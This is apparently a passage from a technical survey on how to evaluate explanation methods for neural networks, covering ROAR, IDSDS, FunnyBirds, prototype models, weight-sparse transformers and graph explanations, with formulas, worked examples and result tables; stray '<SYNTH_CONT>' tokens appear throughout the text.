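To solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). For each explainer, they computed an attribution map for every training and test image and replaced the pixels ranked most important, from 10 to 90 per cent of each image, with the average colour. They then trained networks from scratch on the altered images. If the explainer had found the informative pixels, these networks should do badly.

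In one study, researchers trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. Several popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, though two methods that combined 15 noisy versions of each map did much better.

ROAR makes the blanked images familiar by retraining networks on them, but this gives each explainer its own set of networks. Suppose the original network recognises sparrows by their heads and an explainer correctly marks the head. A new network trained on headless sparrows could learn to use the wings, and its high accuracy would make the correct explanation look poor. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate isn't the one the explainer described. They argue that a sharp fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels mattered to the original network. That is reasonable, but it means a good result on ROAR is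 more informative than a bad one.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that the shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If an explainer outlines a bird exactly, the deletion leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise. The same paper introduced ROAD, which fills the holes with noisy estimates instead of a constant colour and needs no retraining.

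*H-Sets* (2026), which proposes a method for finding groups of features that matter together, uses ROAD because ordinary deletion produces unfamiliar inputs and ROAR takes a lot of computation. But Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing attribution maps without using the model or the data could often improve their ROAR scores, even though such processing can't add information about the model. They traced the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks and found the same pattern with ROAD.

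### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS, to deal with both unfamiliar inputs and differences in calibration. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches and blank out at most one. Before the test, they fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on images of which half are complete and half are missing one random patch. The test uses the same proportions.

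The choice of patch doesn't depend on what is in the image, so the position of the hole can't reveal the class. The choice doesn't depend on an attribution map either, so the same fine-tuned network can be used for every explainer.

For each patch $m$ of image $n$, the researchers record how far the logit of the correct class falls when the patch is missing. They also add up the attribution map's values inside the patch, which gives $A_{n,m}$. The score compares the two rankings:

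$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big(A_{n,1},\dots,A_{n,P}\big),\ \big(f(x_n)-f(x_n^{1}),\dots,f(x_n)-f(x_n^{P})\big)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $P$ is the number of patches, $f$ is the logit, and $x_n^{m}$ is image $n$ without patch $m$. The function $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

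As an example, suppose a photograph of a sparrow has only four patches and a "sparrow" logit of 10. Without the head the logit is 6, without the wing 8, without the branch 9 and without the sky 10.5. Two explainers give these attribution sums, with ranks in brackets:

| Patch | Drop in logit | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 (1) | 30 (1) | 20 (2) |
| Wing | 2 (2) | 10 (3) | 12 (3) |
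| Branch | 1 (3) | 15 (2) | 6 (4) |
| Sky | −0.5 (4) | 5 (4) | 25 (1) |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is $1-6\sum d^2/(P^3-P)$, where $d$ is the difference between a patch's two ranks. Explainer A swaps the wing and the branch, so the squared differences add up to 2 and its score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Explainer B puts the sky first. Its squared differences add up to 12 and its score is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

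Dividing every logit by 4 would change the drops to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.125 but keep their order. The score is therefore unaffected by the kind of calibration change that halved the drop in the earlier example.

IDSDS doesn't remove every difference between models, though. Ranks ignore the size of a drop. If a network relies almost entirely on the head, the other 15 patches of a full grid will have drops close to zero. Their order may be little more than noise, but it will largely determine the score. Using a single logit can also mislead. If removing a patch lowered the logits of all the classes by 2, the probabilities wouldn't change, but IDSDS would treat the patch as important.

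Hase and colleagues' point about retrained models also applies here, because the test evaluates explanations of the fine-tuned network. Hesse and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the probability a ResNet-50 gave the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older design. Their ranking of explainers was also stable when they changed the grid, the filling for the blank patch or the random seed.

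Fine-tuning changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points for most of the networks. The exception was BagNet-33, which rose from 64.21 to 68.37 per cent. Hesse and colleagues checked how similar the fine-tuned networks were to the originals for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, so it is less clear how close the tested BagNet was to its original.

### Results on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods. These are some of the scores, with accuracy after fine-tuning:

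| Network | Explanation | IDSDS | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, noise reference | 0.255 | 76.92 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 76.92 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in | 0.314 | 75.81 |
| BagNet-33 | Built-in | 0.797 | 68.37 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the image being explained. With random noise as the reference, it was the best of the post-hoc methods tested on ResNet-50.

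The B-cos network is the closer match to the ordinary ResNet-50, as it has the same basic architecture and is only about one point less accurate. Its lead is only 0.06, while fine-tuning alone lowered Grad-CAM's score on the ResNet-50 by more than 0.1. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and Integrated Gradients 0.261, but with it, Integrated Gradients scored higher. BagNet's lead is far larger, but its accuracy is 8.5 points lower.

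Hesse and colleagues also plotted each network's best score against its accuracy and found that the more accurate networks tended to have lower scores. Making a ResNet deeper, from 18 layers to 152, raised its accuracy from 70.55 to 78.78 per cent but lowered the scores of its explanations. Removing two standard components, batch normalization and the constants called bias terms, raised the scores but lowered accuracy from 76.92 to 73.28 per cent. ViT-B/16, a transformer, was the most accurate network at 82.74 per cent, and explainers did worse on it than on ResNet-50. They did better on VGG-16, which had an accuracy of 72.07 per cent.

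Hesse and colleagues see this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The pattern is fairly clear, but what it shows about explainability depends on what single deletions can measure.

### Does single deletion favour networks that add up patches?

A BagNet comes close to adding up separate pieces of evidence. Brendel and Bethge show that altering several regions of an image that are far enough apart changes a BagNet's logit by the sum of the changes from altering each region alone. For BagNet-33, the regions must be more than 33 pixels apart. Deleting patches one at a time therefore reveals most of how a BagNet uses them.

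The same isn't true of a network that combines patches in more complicated ways. For example, a network might recognise a sparrow if it finds either the head or the wing. Removing just one of them changes nothing, because the other is still there. IDSDS would therefore rate both patches as no more important than the sky, and a heatmap that sensibly highlighted them would not score any better for it. Edin and colleagues expect measures based on correlations to have trouble with such interactions.

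Brendel and Bethge tested how far ordinary networks depart from simple addition. They found few interactions between distant parts of the image in VGG-16, and more in deeper and more accurate networks. Hesse and colleagues' scores follow a similar order, with VGG-16 ahead of ResNet-50 and shallow ResNets ahead of deep ones. So at least part of the trade-off Hesse and colleagues found may be between accuracy and additivity.

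Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletions ignore combinations of patches. They argue that every explanation has to simplify, because the only exact account of what a network does is the network itself, which people can't understand. No single level of simplicity is correct, and other deletion tests make similar simplifications. This is a good defence of comparing heatmaps for one network, because the same simplification applies to every heatmap. It is weaker when the networks differ, because treating patches as independent is nearly accurate for a BagNet but may be badly wrong for a deep ResNet.

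BagNet's high score still reflects a real advantage of adding up patches, which makes a network easier to explain with a heatmap. A heatmap has one number per location and can't describe combinations. But the result doesn't show that built-in explanations are generally more faithful than post-hoc ones. A useful test would be to run Integrated Gradients on the BagNet. If it also scored about 0.8, the type of network would account for most of the gap.

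Post-hoc methods could also score higher than they did on ResNet-50. A researcher could blank out each patch of the fine-tuned network's input in turn and report the drops in the logit as the explanation. Apart from ties, this would score exactly 1 on any network, because the explanation and the correct answer would be the same numbers. It would beat BagNet's built-in heatmap without showing anything about how patches work together.

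In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) uses IDSDS to test an explainer with a similar advantage. DECAF gradually reveals two versions of an image, one with a certain patch and one without it, and records the difference between the network's outputs for the two at each stage. Once both versions are fully revealed, this difference equals the drop that IDSDS uses as the correct answer. DECAF outperformed the general-purpose methods it was compared with on ImageNet, but that is partly to be expected from its design.

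In another DECAF experiment, on 72 networks, changing only how the images were revealed increased the networks' total response by nearly 80 per cent but hardly changed the part that agreed with the final difference. Most of the extra response came from pairs of images whose complete versions produced almost the same output. Incremental deletion, which measures responses to partly deleted images, can therefore pick up a lot of activity that has little to do with the complete image.

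Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that the field has put almost all its effort into building and comparing explanation methods and should now ask how interpretable the models themselves are. The natural way to measure this is to use one explainer for every model, but the choice of explainer can still affect the result. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) ranked six vision models partly by how well people's clicks on an image matched a heatmap. When a different explainer produced the heatmaps, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.714 with the old one, which isn't statistically significant with only six models (p = 0.111).

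### Converting a trained network

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by keeping most of the network and changing only the part that provides the explanation. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) did this in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* with KMEx, which turns a trained image network into a prototype model.

KMEx keeps the network's encoder, which turns an image into an embedding. For each class, it sorts the embeddings of the training images into clusters with the standard k-means algorithm and uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype. It then discards the network's classifier and gives each new image the class of the nearest prototype. It shows what each prototype stands for by displaying the training images closest to that prototype.

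Gautam and colleagues converted ResNet34 networks trained on seven datasets, changing their accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 85.6 to 85.3 per cent. This nearly eliminates the accuracy difference that complicates the comparison with BagNet.

They also compared attribution maps for the original and converted networks, using layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. A divergence of 0 would mean identical maps. On CIFAR-10, the divergence from the original network's maps was 0.117 for KMEx and 0.896 for a ProtoPNet with the same type of encoder.

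Gautam and colleagues treat low divergence as a sign of faithfulness, but divergence measures how much a model's maps differ from another network's. ProtoPNet trains its encoder along with its prototypes, so its maps may differ from the original network's because it works differently, and they could still describe ProtoPNet accurately. KMEx shares an encoder with the original network, so their maps are likely to look alike.

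Keeping the encoder fixed is more informative for studying the prototypes. Gautam and colleagues kept the encoders of trained prototype models and replaced their prototypes with KMEx's. On photographs of house numbers, a measure of overlap between prototypes fell from 0.967 to 0.513 for the model FLINT, which suggests that its original prototypes were redundant. For ProtoPNet, the overlap rose from 0.173 to 0.276. FLINT's result needs some caution because the measure depends on each model's own definition of similarity, which KMEx also replaced.

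Gautam and colleagues say KMEx isn't a post-hoc method, because it produces "another model". Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two models make the same prediction for a particular image, and the original classifier didn't use the prototypes. A hospital using the original ResNet34 therefore couldn't treat the prototypes as the reasons for that model's decisions, but it could switch to the converted network with little loss of accuracy. Because the two models share an encoder, a researcher comparing a heatmap of the original with a KMEx prototype also avoids many of the differences that would otherwise exist between them.

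### Matching models by their loss

The opposite approach is to let the networks differ in almost every weight but make sure that they perform equally well. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. In some of the models, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections, which a person might be able to follow.

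The explanation here is a circuit, a small part of the network that can do a particular task alone. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning procedure removed as many nodes (mostly neurons and the channels they read from or write to) as possible while keeping the loss, a measure of prediction error, at a chosen level. The procedure removed a node by freezing its activity at its average over the training data. Gao and colleagues then counted the connections left in the circuit.

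They compared a sparse model with a dense one, meaning an ordinary model without the sparsity restriction, that had about the same loss on the training data. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Both models had the same tasks, pruning procedure and standard of performance, so the result is about the models, and differences in overall ability can't easily explain it.

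Part of the gap may come from how Gao and colleagues counted connections. Any nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as a connection, and the procedure removes whole nodes, not individual connections. If ten neurons each read from ten channels, a dense circuit has 100 connections even when 80 hardly matter, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes might have 20. They say pruning the connections directly would be better.

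Models matched on loss can still differ in how much computing power they need. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much for training and use as dense models of similar ability, so with equal computing power, the dense model would be much more capable. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, so this is a bigger drawback than BagNet's lower accuracy.

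A small circuit isn't necessarily understandable or faithful. Freezing most of a network at its average activity can create combinations of activity that never occur in normal use, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs recurs inside the network. Gao and colleagues accept that the test is imperfect. They also examined three circuits by hand, which provides better evidence than the size comparison.

One circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly. The complete model, before pruning, made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which hints that they may use a similar mechanism.

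A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether people can interpret single weights. It included a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and another dense model as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an interpretable role, a far larger share than in the dense models.

None of this directly explains a dense model already in use. To explain one, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate one's activity into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and Gao and colleagues call the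 results preliminary.

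## Can explanations of images be turned into one common form?

IDSDS needs a heatmap, which rules out explanations such as ProtoPNet's pairs of matching image patches. A year before publishing IDSDS, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tried to get round this problem in *FunnyBirds* by converting each explanation into a list of how much each part of a bird, such as the beak or tail, mattered to the prediction. They could then run the same tests on heatmaps, prototypes and other kinds of explanation.

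### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds is a set of computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has the same plain body with five parts attached, which Hesse and colleagues chose from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 6 kinds of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails. They picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random to be the species. They also varied the lighting and viewpoint, and scattered objects in the background. There are 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4 per cent of the test birds correctly.

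Because the birds are 3D models, a researcher can render the same scene without the beak and leave no blank patch. A beakless bird would still be out of distribution for a network that had only seen complete ones, so Hesse and colleagues removed a random number of parts, from zero to all five, in half of the training images. A bird with missing parts can match several species, so the training counts every species that has all the remaining parts as correct. As with IDSDS, one network can then be used to test every post-hoc method.

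### From an explanation to a list of parts

Hesse and colleagues call the two conversion rules interface functions. One gives each part a number, its part importance. The other returns the set of parts that count as important, given a threshold $t$. How they work depends on the form of the explanation:

| Form of explanation | Part importance | A part counts as important if |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (Grad-CAM, BagNet, B-cos) | Sum of the map's values inside the part's outline | it has more than $t$ per cent of the map's total |
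| Attention (Rollout) | The same sum, but not for a chosen class | it has more than $t$ per cent of the map's total |
| Binary map (LIME) | Undefined | $t$ per cent of its pixels are highlighted |
| Prototypes (ProtoPNet) | Similarity times class weight inside each prototype's bounding box, summed over the prototypes | $t$ per cent of its pixels lie inside the boxes |

Rollout is a post-hoc method for transformers that combines their attention weights, which control how much each image patch draws on the others. LIME hides random combinations of image regions and fits a simple model to the results. Here, LIME produces a map that marks each pixel as either important or not.

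The rule for prototypes is the least obvious. ProtoPNet draws a rectangle, the bounding box, around the area where a prototype matched best. Suppose one prototype has a similarity of 3 and a box around the tail, another has a similarity of 2 and a box around the whole bird, and both have a class weight of 1. Each tail pixel gets 3 + 2 = 5, and each wing pixel gets 2. If the tail covers 300 pixels and the wings cover 800, the tail's importance is 300 × 5 = 1,500 and the wings' is 800 × 2 = 1,600. The wings score higher because they cover more pixels and the second prototype's box includes the whole bird.

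The threshold also matters. The evaluation tries many values and keeps the one that best balances tests that reward naming enough parts against a test that penalises naming too many. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which uses FunnyBirds to test a new version of Integrated Gradients, gives the range as 0.01 to 0.50. In an example included with the *FunnyBirds Framework* code, the best threshold for one explainer was about 0.016, so a part needed only 1.6 per cent of the heatmap's total to count as important. A user would probably not have noticed a part with so small a share. Proszewska and Siddharth's choice of the best of nine thresholds on graphs had the same drawback.

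### Six tests

Suppose a network gives a bird's correct species a logit of 10, and a researcher converts a heatmap for that prediction into parts:

| Part | Drop in logit when removed | Share of heatmap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4 | 40 |
| Tail | 2 | 15 |
| Eyes | 1 | 8 |
| Wings | 0.2 | 25 |
| Feet | 0.1 | 2 |

The other 10 per cent of the heatmap lies on the body and the background. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the important parts are the beak, the tail and the wings.

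The preservation check (PC) measures sufficiency. The researcher removes the eyes and the feet, keeps the three important parts, and records whether the network still predicts the same species. The deletion check (DC) measures necessity: the researcher removes the three important parts and records whether the prediction changes. Over $N$ images, the scores are

$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[c(x_n^{\text{keep}})=c(x_n)\big],\qquad \mathrm{DC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[c(x_n^{\text{cut}})\neq c(x_n)\big]$$

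Here $c$ is the predicted species, $x_n^{\text{keep}}$ is image $n$ with only its important parts, and $x_n^{\text{cut}}$ is the same image without them. The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

An explanation that names all five parts would do well on both checks. Distractibility (D) therefore measures how many irrelevant things the explanation names:

$$\mathrm{D}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|P_n\cap U_n|}{|U_n|}$$

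$P_n$ is the set of important parts according to the explanation. $U_n$ contains every bird part and background object whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5 per cent. In the example, these include the wings and the feet. If the image also has two background objects that make no difference, the heatmap has wrongly marked one of four irrelevant things, and the bird scores 0.75.

The 5 per cent rule is flawed for comparing networks because two networks that always give the same probabilities can have different distractibility scores. Adding 10 to the logits of all 50 species would raise the correct species' logit from 10 to 20 but leave every probability the same. Removing the eyes would then lower that logit by exactly 5 per cent instead of 10, and adding slightly more than 10 would make the eyes count as irrelevant.

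Another test, the controlled synthetic data check, compares the important parts with the combinations of parts that are enough to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues average it with the preservation and deletion checks, then average the result with distractibility to get a completeness score.

Their measure of correctness is single deletion (SD), which works like IDSDS but with bird parts in place of squares:

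$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

For each image, $\rho_n$ is Spearman's correlation between the parts' importances and the drops in the logit. The heatmap above ranks the wings second instead of fourth, which pushes the tail and the eyes down one place each. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7, and the bird scores 0.85.

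The last test, target sensitivity (TS), measures contrastivity. Suppose a bird shares only its beak and tail with species A, and only its wings and feet with species B. The researcher produces one explanation of the network's score for A, $e_A$, and another of its score for B, $e_B$. The beak and tail should be more important in $e_A$, and the wings and feet in $e_B$:

$$\mathrm{TS}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\big[I_A(e_A)>I_A(e_B)\big]+\big[I_B(e_B)>I_B(e_A)\big]\Big)$$

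$I_A$ is the total importance of the two parts the bird shares with A, and $I_B$ is the total for the two parts it shares with B. The test includes only images for which the network relies more on the parts shared with A when scoring A, and more on the parts shared with B when scoring B.

An explainer's overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity, which are three of the twelve qualities on the Co-12 list.

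### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of a network and an explainer, including these:

| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
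| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet | Built-in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| VGG16 | LIME | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

BagNet came first, as it did on ImageNet, but this time it was also as accurate as the ordinary ResNet-50, so it didn't give up accuracy for its lead. Both networks classified nearly every bird correctly. The dataset does suit BagNet, because the species differ in which parts they have and not in how the parts are arranged, so a network can ignore arrangement and still tell them apart. The best correctness score, however, was 0.79, for RISE on ViT-B/16. RISE is a post-hoc method that hides random areas of the image and records the effect on the output.

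The B-cos network scores only 0.01 higher overall than Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50, which is too close to call. When Hesse and colleagues trained ordinary networks a second time and tested two explainers on them, the mean scores changed by 0.003 to 0.039. The B-cos network was clearly better on correctness and clearly worse on contrastivity. The choice of network made a much bigger difference to Grad-CAM, which scored 0.86 on VGG16, 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 results alone would therefore suggest that built-in explanations are better than Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM on VGG16 scores higher than the B-cos network.

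The correctness scores look better than they are, because the formula turns a correlation of 0 into a score of 0.5. An explainer that ranked the parts at random would therefore score about 0.5. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.10, and BagNet's 0.76 to one of 0.52. The DECAF study repeated the test for RISE on ResNet-50 and got 0.558, almost exactly the published score, from an average correlation of 0.115.

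Hesse and colleagues found that correctness was a weakness of every method. They suggest either that explainers can find the important areas but not rank them, or that a heatmap is too simple a description of the network. The dataset may also be partly responsible. It has only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so when one part is removed, the other four usually still identify the bird. The network may therefore hardly react to a single removal, which is the same problem as with IDSDS.

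The correct ranking also depends on how the parts are removed. On VGG16, a simple explainer that removes each part from the 3D scene and reports the size of the change in the network's output matched the FunnyBirds ranking perfectly. Filling in the parts from the surrounding pixels or covering them with background texture instead gave an average correlation of only 0.324 across three networks. Some of that gap presumably comes from the networks never having seen such images in training. Even so, a FunnyBirds score describes how well an explanation predicts the effect of one particular kind of removal.

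The birds are also much simpler than photographs, and Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images too. You's results support this recommendation. On FunnyBirds, Integrated Gradients worked better with its usual reference image than with random noise (correlations of 0.271 and 0.200), but on ImageNet it worked better with random noise (0.295, compared with 0.242 for the usual image).

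### A missing score counted as zero

LIME's mean score of 0.30 on VGG16 is misleading because it includes zeros for two of the three tests. Single deletion and target sensitivity both require part importances, which Hesse and colleagues left undefined for binary maps such as LIME's, so they entered 0 for both. On the third test, completeness, LIME scored 0.91, the same as Grad-CAM on that network.

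A zero on single deletion would mean that LIME had ranked the parts in exactly the reverse of the correct order on every image, which is a much stronger claim than "not available". Random importances would score about 0.5 on each test and raise LIME's mean to (0.91 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.64. Adding meaningless numbers to LIME's output would therefore more than double its score and move it ahead of ProtoPNet.

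The gap in LIME's results could have been avoided by using the weights of the simple model it fits as an attribution map. That model has a weight for each region of the image, so every part would have been given an importance.

Rollout's zero for contrastivity is easier to defend. Rollout gives the same map for every species, so neither inequality in the target sensitivity formula could hold, and the score would be 0 anyway. The map also wouldn't help a user who wants to know why the network predicted one species rather than another. Even so, Rollout's mean of 0.52 doesn't show that it matched BagNet on correctness.

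*ConEx* (2026) deals with this kind of problem more sensibly. It introduces a method that draws heatmaps from concepts, but leaves out a comparison with Visual-TCAV, an obvious rival, and explains why. Visual-TCAV maps one concept at a time, chosen by the user. A single concept is unlikely to explain a whole prediction, so the usual deletion tests would always put Visual-TCAV at a disadvantage.

### Why did ProtoPNet score so badly?

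ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so its explanations seemed much worse than random ones. This is strange for a model whose prototypes are part of the computation. Hesse and colleagues blamed similarities that make little sense to people and prototypes that point to the wrong place.

A programming error caused most of the problem. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) report in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* that they found it when Hesse and colleagues published their code. Fixing it raised the same model's correctness from 0.24 to 0.75 and its contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56, but hardly changed its completeness scores. Only correctness and contrastivity are based on part importances, so the error was probably in the conversion to part importances. The corrected mean is about 0.69, level with Grad-CAM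 on ResNet-50.

Opłatek and colleagues had originally set out to challenge the bounding boxes. In one of their examples, a prototype's box covers almost the entire bird, and the eyes get an importance of 333 when they should get 0. Their alternative uses the similarity map, which records how well each location matches the prototype. They multiply each map by the prototype's class weight and add up the maps to make an ordinary attribution map. In the corrected code, this changed the scores as follows:

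| ProtoPNet | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Error fixed, bounding boxes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Error fixed, similarity maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Fixing the error added about 0.20 to the mean, and changing the conversion added about 0.05. The correctness of 0.83 is higher than any of the 24 original scores, which reverses the conclusion that ProtoPNet's explanations are unusually incorrect.

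Which conversion is fairer depends on what the test is for. The similarity maps are closer to what the model computes, as Opłatek and colleagues argue. However, people who use ProtoPNet often see the boxes, and a loose box can mislead them even when the map behind it is good. The boxes scored higher than the maps on the preservation and deletion checks, but Opłatek and colleagues attribute this to the boxes marking too many parts as important.

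Contrastivity remains weak with either conversion. The scores of 0.56 and 0.64 are not far above chance, while Integrated Gradients reached 0.98 on an ordinary ResNet-50.

Hesse and colleagues also checked ProtoPNet's prototypes without converting them into part importances. They tested whether the two patches in each of ProtoPNet's matching pairs shared any type of bird part, and only 510 of 1,000 pairs did. In 26.3 per cent of cases, the patch from the test image didn't touch any bird part, and in 18.5 per cent it contained four or five of them.

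About 69 per cent of the roughly 737 patches that touched at least one part shared a part with their prototype. Some of these matches mean little, because a patch that covers nearly the whole bird will share a part with almost any prototype.

This check is closer to what ProtoPNet's explanation is supposed to show, but it also depends on where the model draws its patches. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) found that the visualisation methods of ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree, don't correctly identify the regions of interest in real photographs. General-purpose attribution methods picked out more faithful patches for the same models. In some of the 490 failures, the prototype may therefore have responded to the right part but the patch was drawn in the wrong place.

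### Later prototype models

The uncorrected scores are still in use. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) lists ProtoPNet's 0.24 and 0.46 next to an average of about 0.88 for its own model, which compares each image with a few training images. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.73 for its prototype model and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's corrected score would reduce that lead from 0.25 to about 0.04, and with similarity maps the lead would disappear.

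Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, tested three more prototype models along with their own, ProtoFM. They used yet another conversion. For an image location $i$ and a class $d$, the importance is

$$I_{i,d}=\sum_{n}\frac{A_{i,n}}{\sum_j A_{j,n}}\,W_{d,n}\,h_n$$

where $A_{i,n}$ is how strongly location $i$ belongs to prototype $n$, $h_n$ is how strongly the prototype is present in the image, and $W_{d,n}$ is its weight for the class. The fraction divides each prototype's contribution among the locations, so the importances of all the locations add up to the class score. A prototype that covers a large area gets no extra credit for it, unlike one with a large bounding box.

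Turbé and colleagues report a mean of 0.92 for ProtoFM and say that it beats all 24 original combinations. But their means match an average of five scores, the usual three plus accuracy and insensitivity to the background. With the original three-score formula, ProtoFM has a mean of 0.88 and BagNet has 0.90. With five scores, BagNet would have 0.94, still ahead of ProtoFM. The two extra scores raise the means of weak explanations most, because nearly every model gets close to 1 on both. PIP-Net, another prototype model, has a mean of 0.64 with five scores and 0.40 with three.

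PIP-Net's target sensitivity was exactly 0. Turbé and colleagues conclude that its prototypes often fail to highlight the features that the model uses to tell species apart. Random importances would score about 0.5, so this conclusion, even if right, doesn't fully explain the 0. The explanations may have been empty. PIP-Net used only two prototypes per prediction on average, and if neither has any weight for the two comparison species, all the importances are 0. The target sensitivity formula counts these ties as failures, so the 0 would be another missing score.

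### What the conversion leaves out

Hesse and colleagues warn that comparing different types of explanation is "not absolutely fair". People read explanations in different ways, so there may be no single correct way to define the interface functions, and some explanations suit the conversion better than others. They still defend the comparison, arguing that finding and ranking the important regions are basic tasks for any explainer. They also doubt that one score is enough to compare methods.

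Their defence works well for heatmaps, which are already lists of important locations. A prototype explanation loses more, because reducing it to five numbers removes the training image that was supposed to make it understandable. ProtoPNet could match a beak with a foot and still get a perfect score, as long as it gave the beak the right importance.

The common form also leaves out the number of prototypes behind each prediction. ProtoViT, a prototype model built on a transformer, did fairly well in Turbé and colleagues' tests, with a mean of 0.78 across three scores. Those scores count all the prototypes that contributed to a prediction, an average of 504, but the summaries that such models present to users typically show three or four. ProtoViT also got 0 on a test of whether each prototype consistently stands for the same type of bird part, while PIP-Net got 1. ProtoViT's part importances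 were therefore more faithful than PIP-Net's, but its prototypes were less readable, and the common form records only the part importances.

The choice of parts can favour some methods too. *ConEx* used the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as its concepts in its FunnyBirds tests. A method that is given the regions the test will score has an advantage over one that has to find them in the pixels.

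The approach only works when someone can define the parts and remove them cleanly, which is difficult outside a synthetic dataset. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended it to black-and-white images, tables and time series, again with data they generated. They focused on post-hoc methods that score each input feature, so they didn't have to decide how to convert a prototype. *FunnyNodules* (2025) offers artificial images of lung nodules with adjustable features, but states that results on them don't transfer directly to real scans.

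## Can explanations of graphs be turned into one common form?

FunnyBirds could use a list of part importances as its common form because every bird has the same five parts. Graphs have no standard parts, so Proszewska and Siddharth's framework, AIM, uses two forms. It turns each instance-level explanation into a subgraph of the input and each model-level explanation into a small separate graph. Its ten scores are grouped into accuracy, instance-level and model-level, which give AIM its name. The results table includes ordinary graph neural networks alongside ProtGNN and KerGNN, which Serra and Niepert declined to compare with other networks.

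The subgraphs are induced, meaning that an explanation is a set of nodes plus every edge between them.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A1: instance-level accuracy | Overlap between the explanation and the nodes known to be correct |
| A2: model-level accuracy | Similarity between the learned graphs and the patterns known to be correct |
| I1: sufficiency | Whether the prediction survives when the explanation stays and other nodes go |
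| I2: necessity | Whether the prediction changes when the explanation goes |
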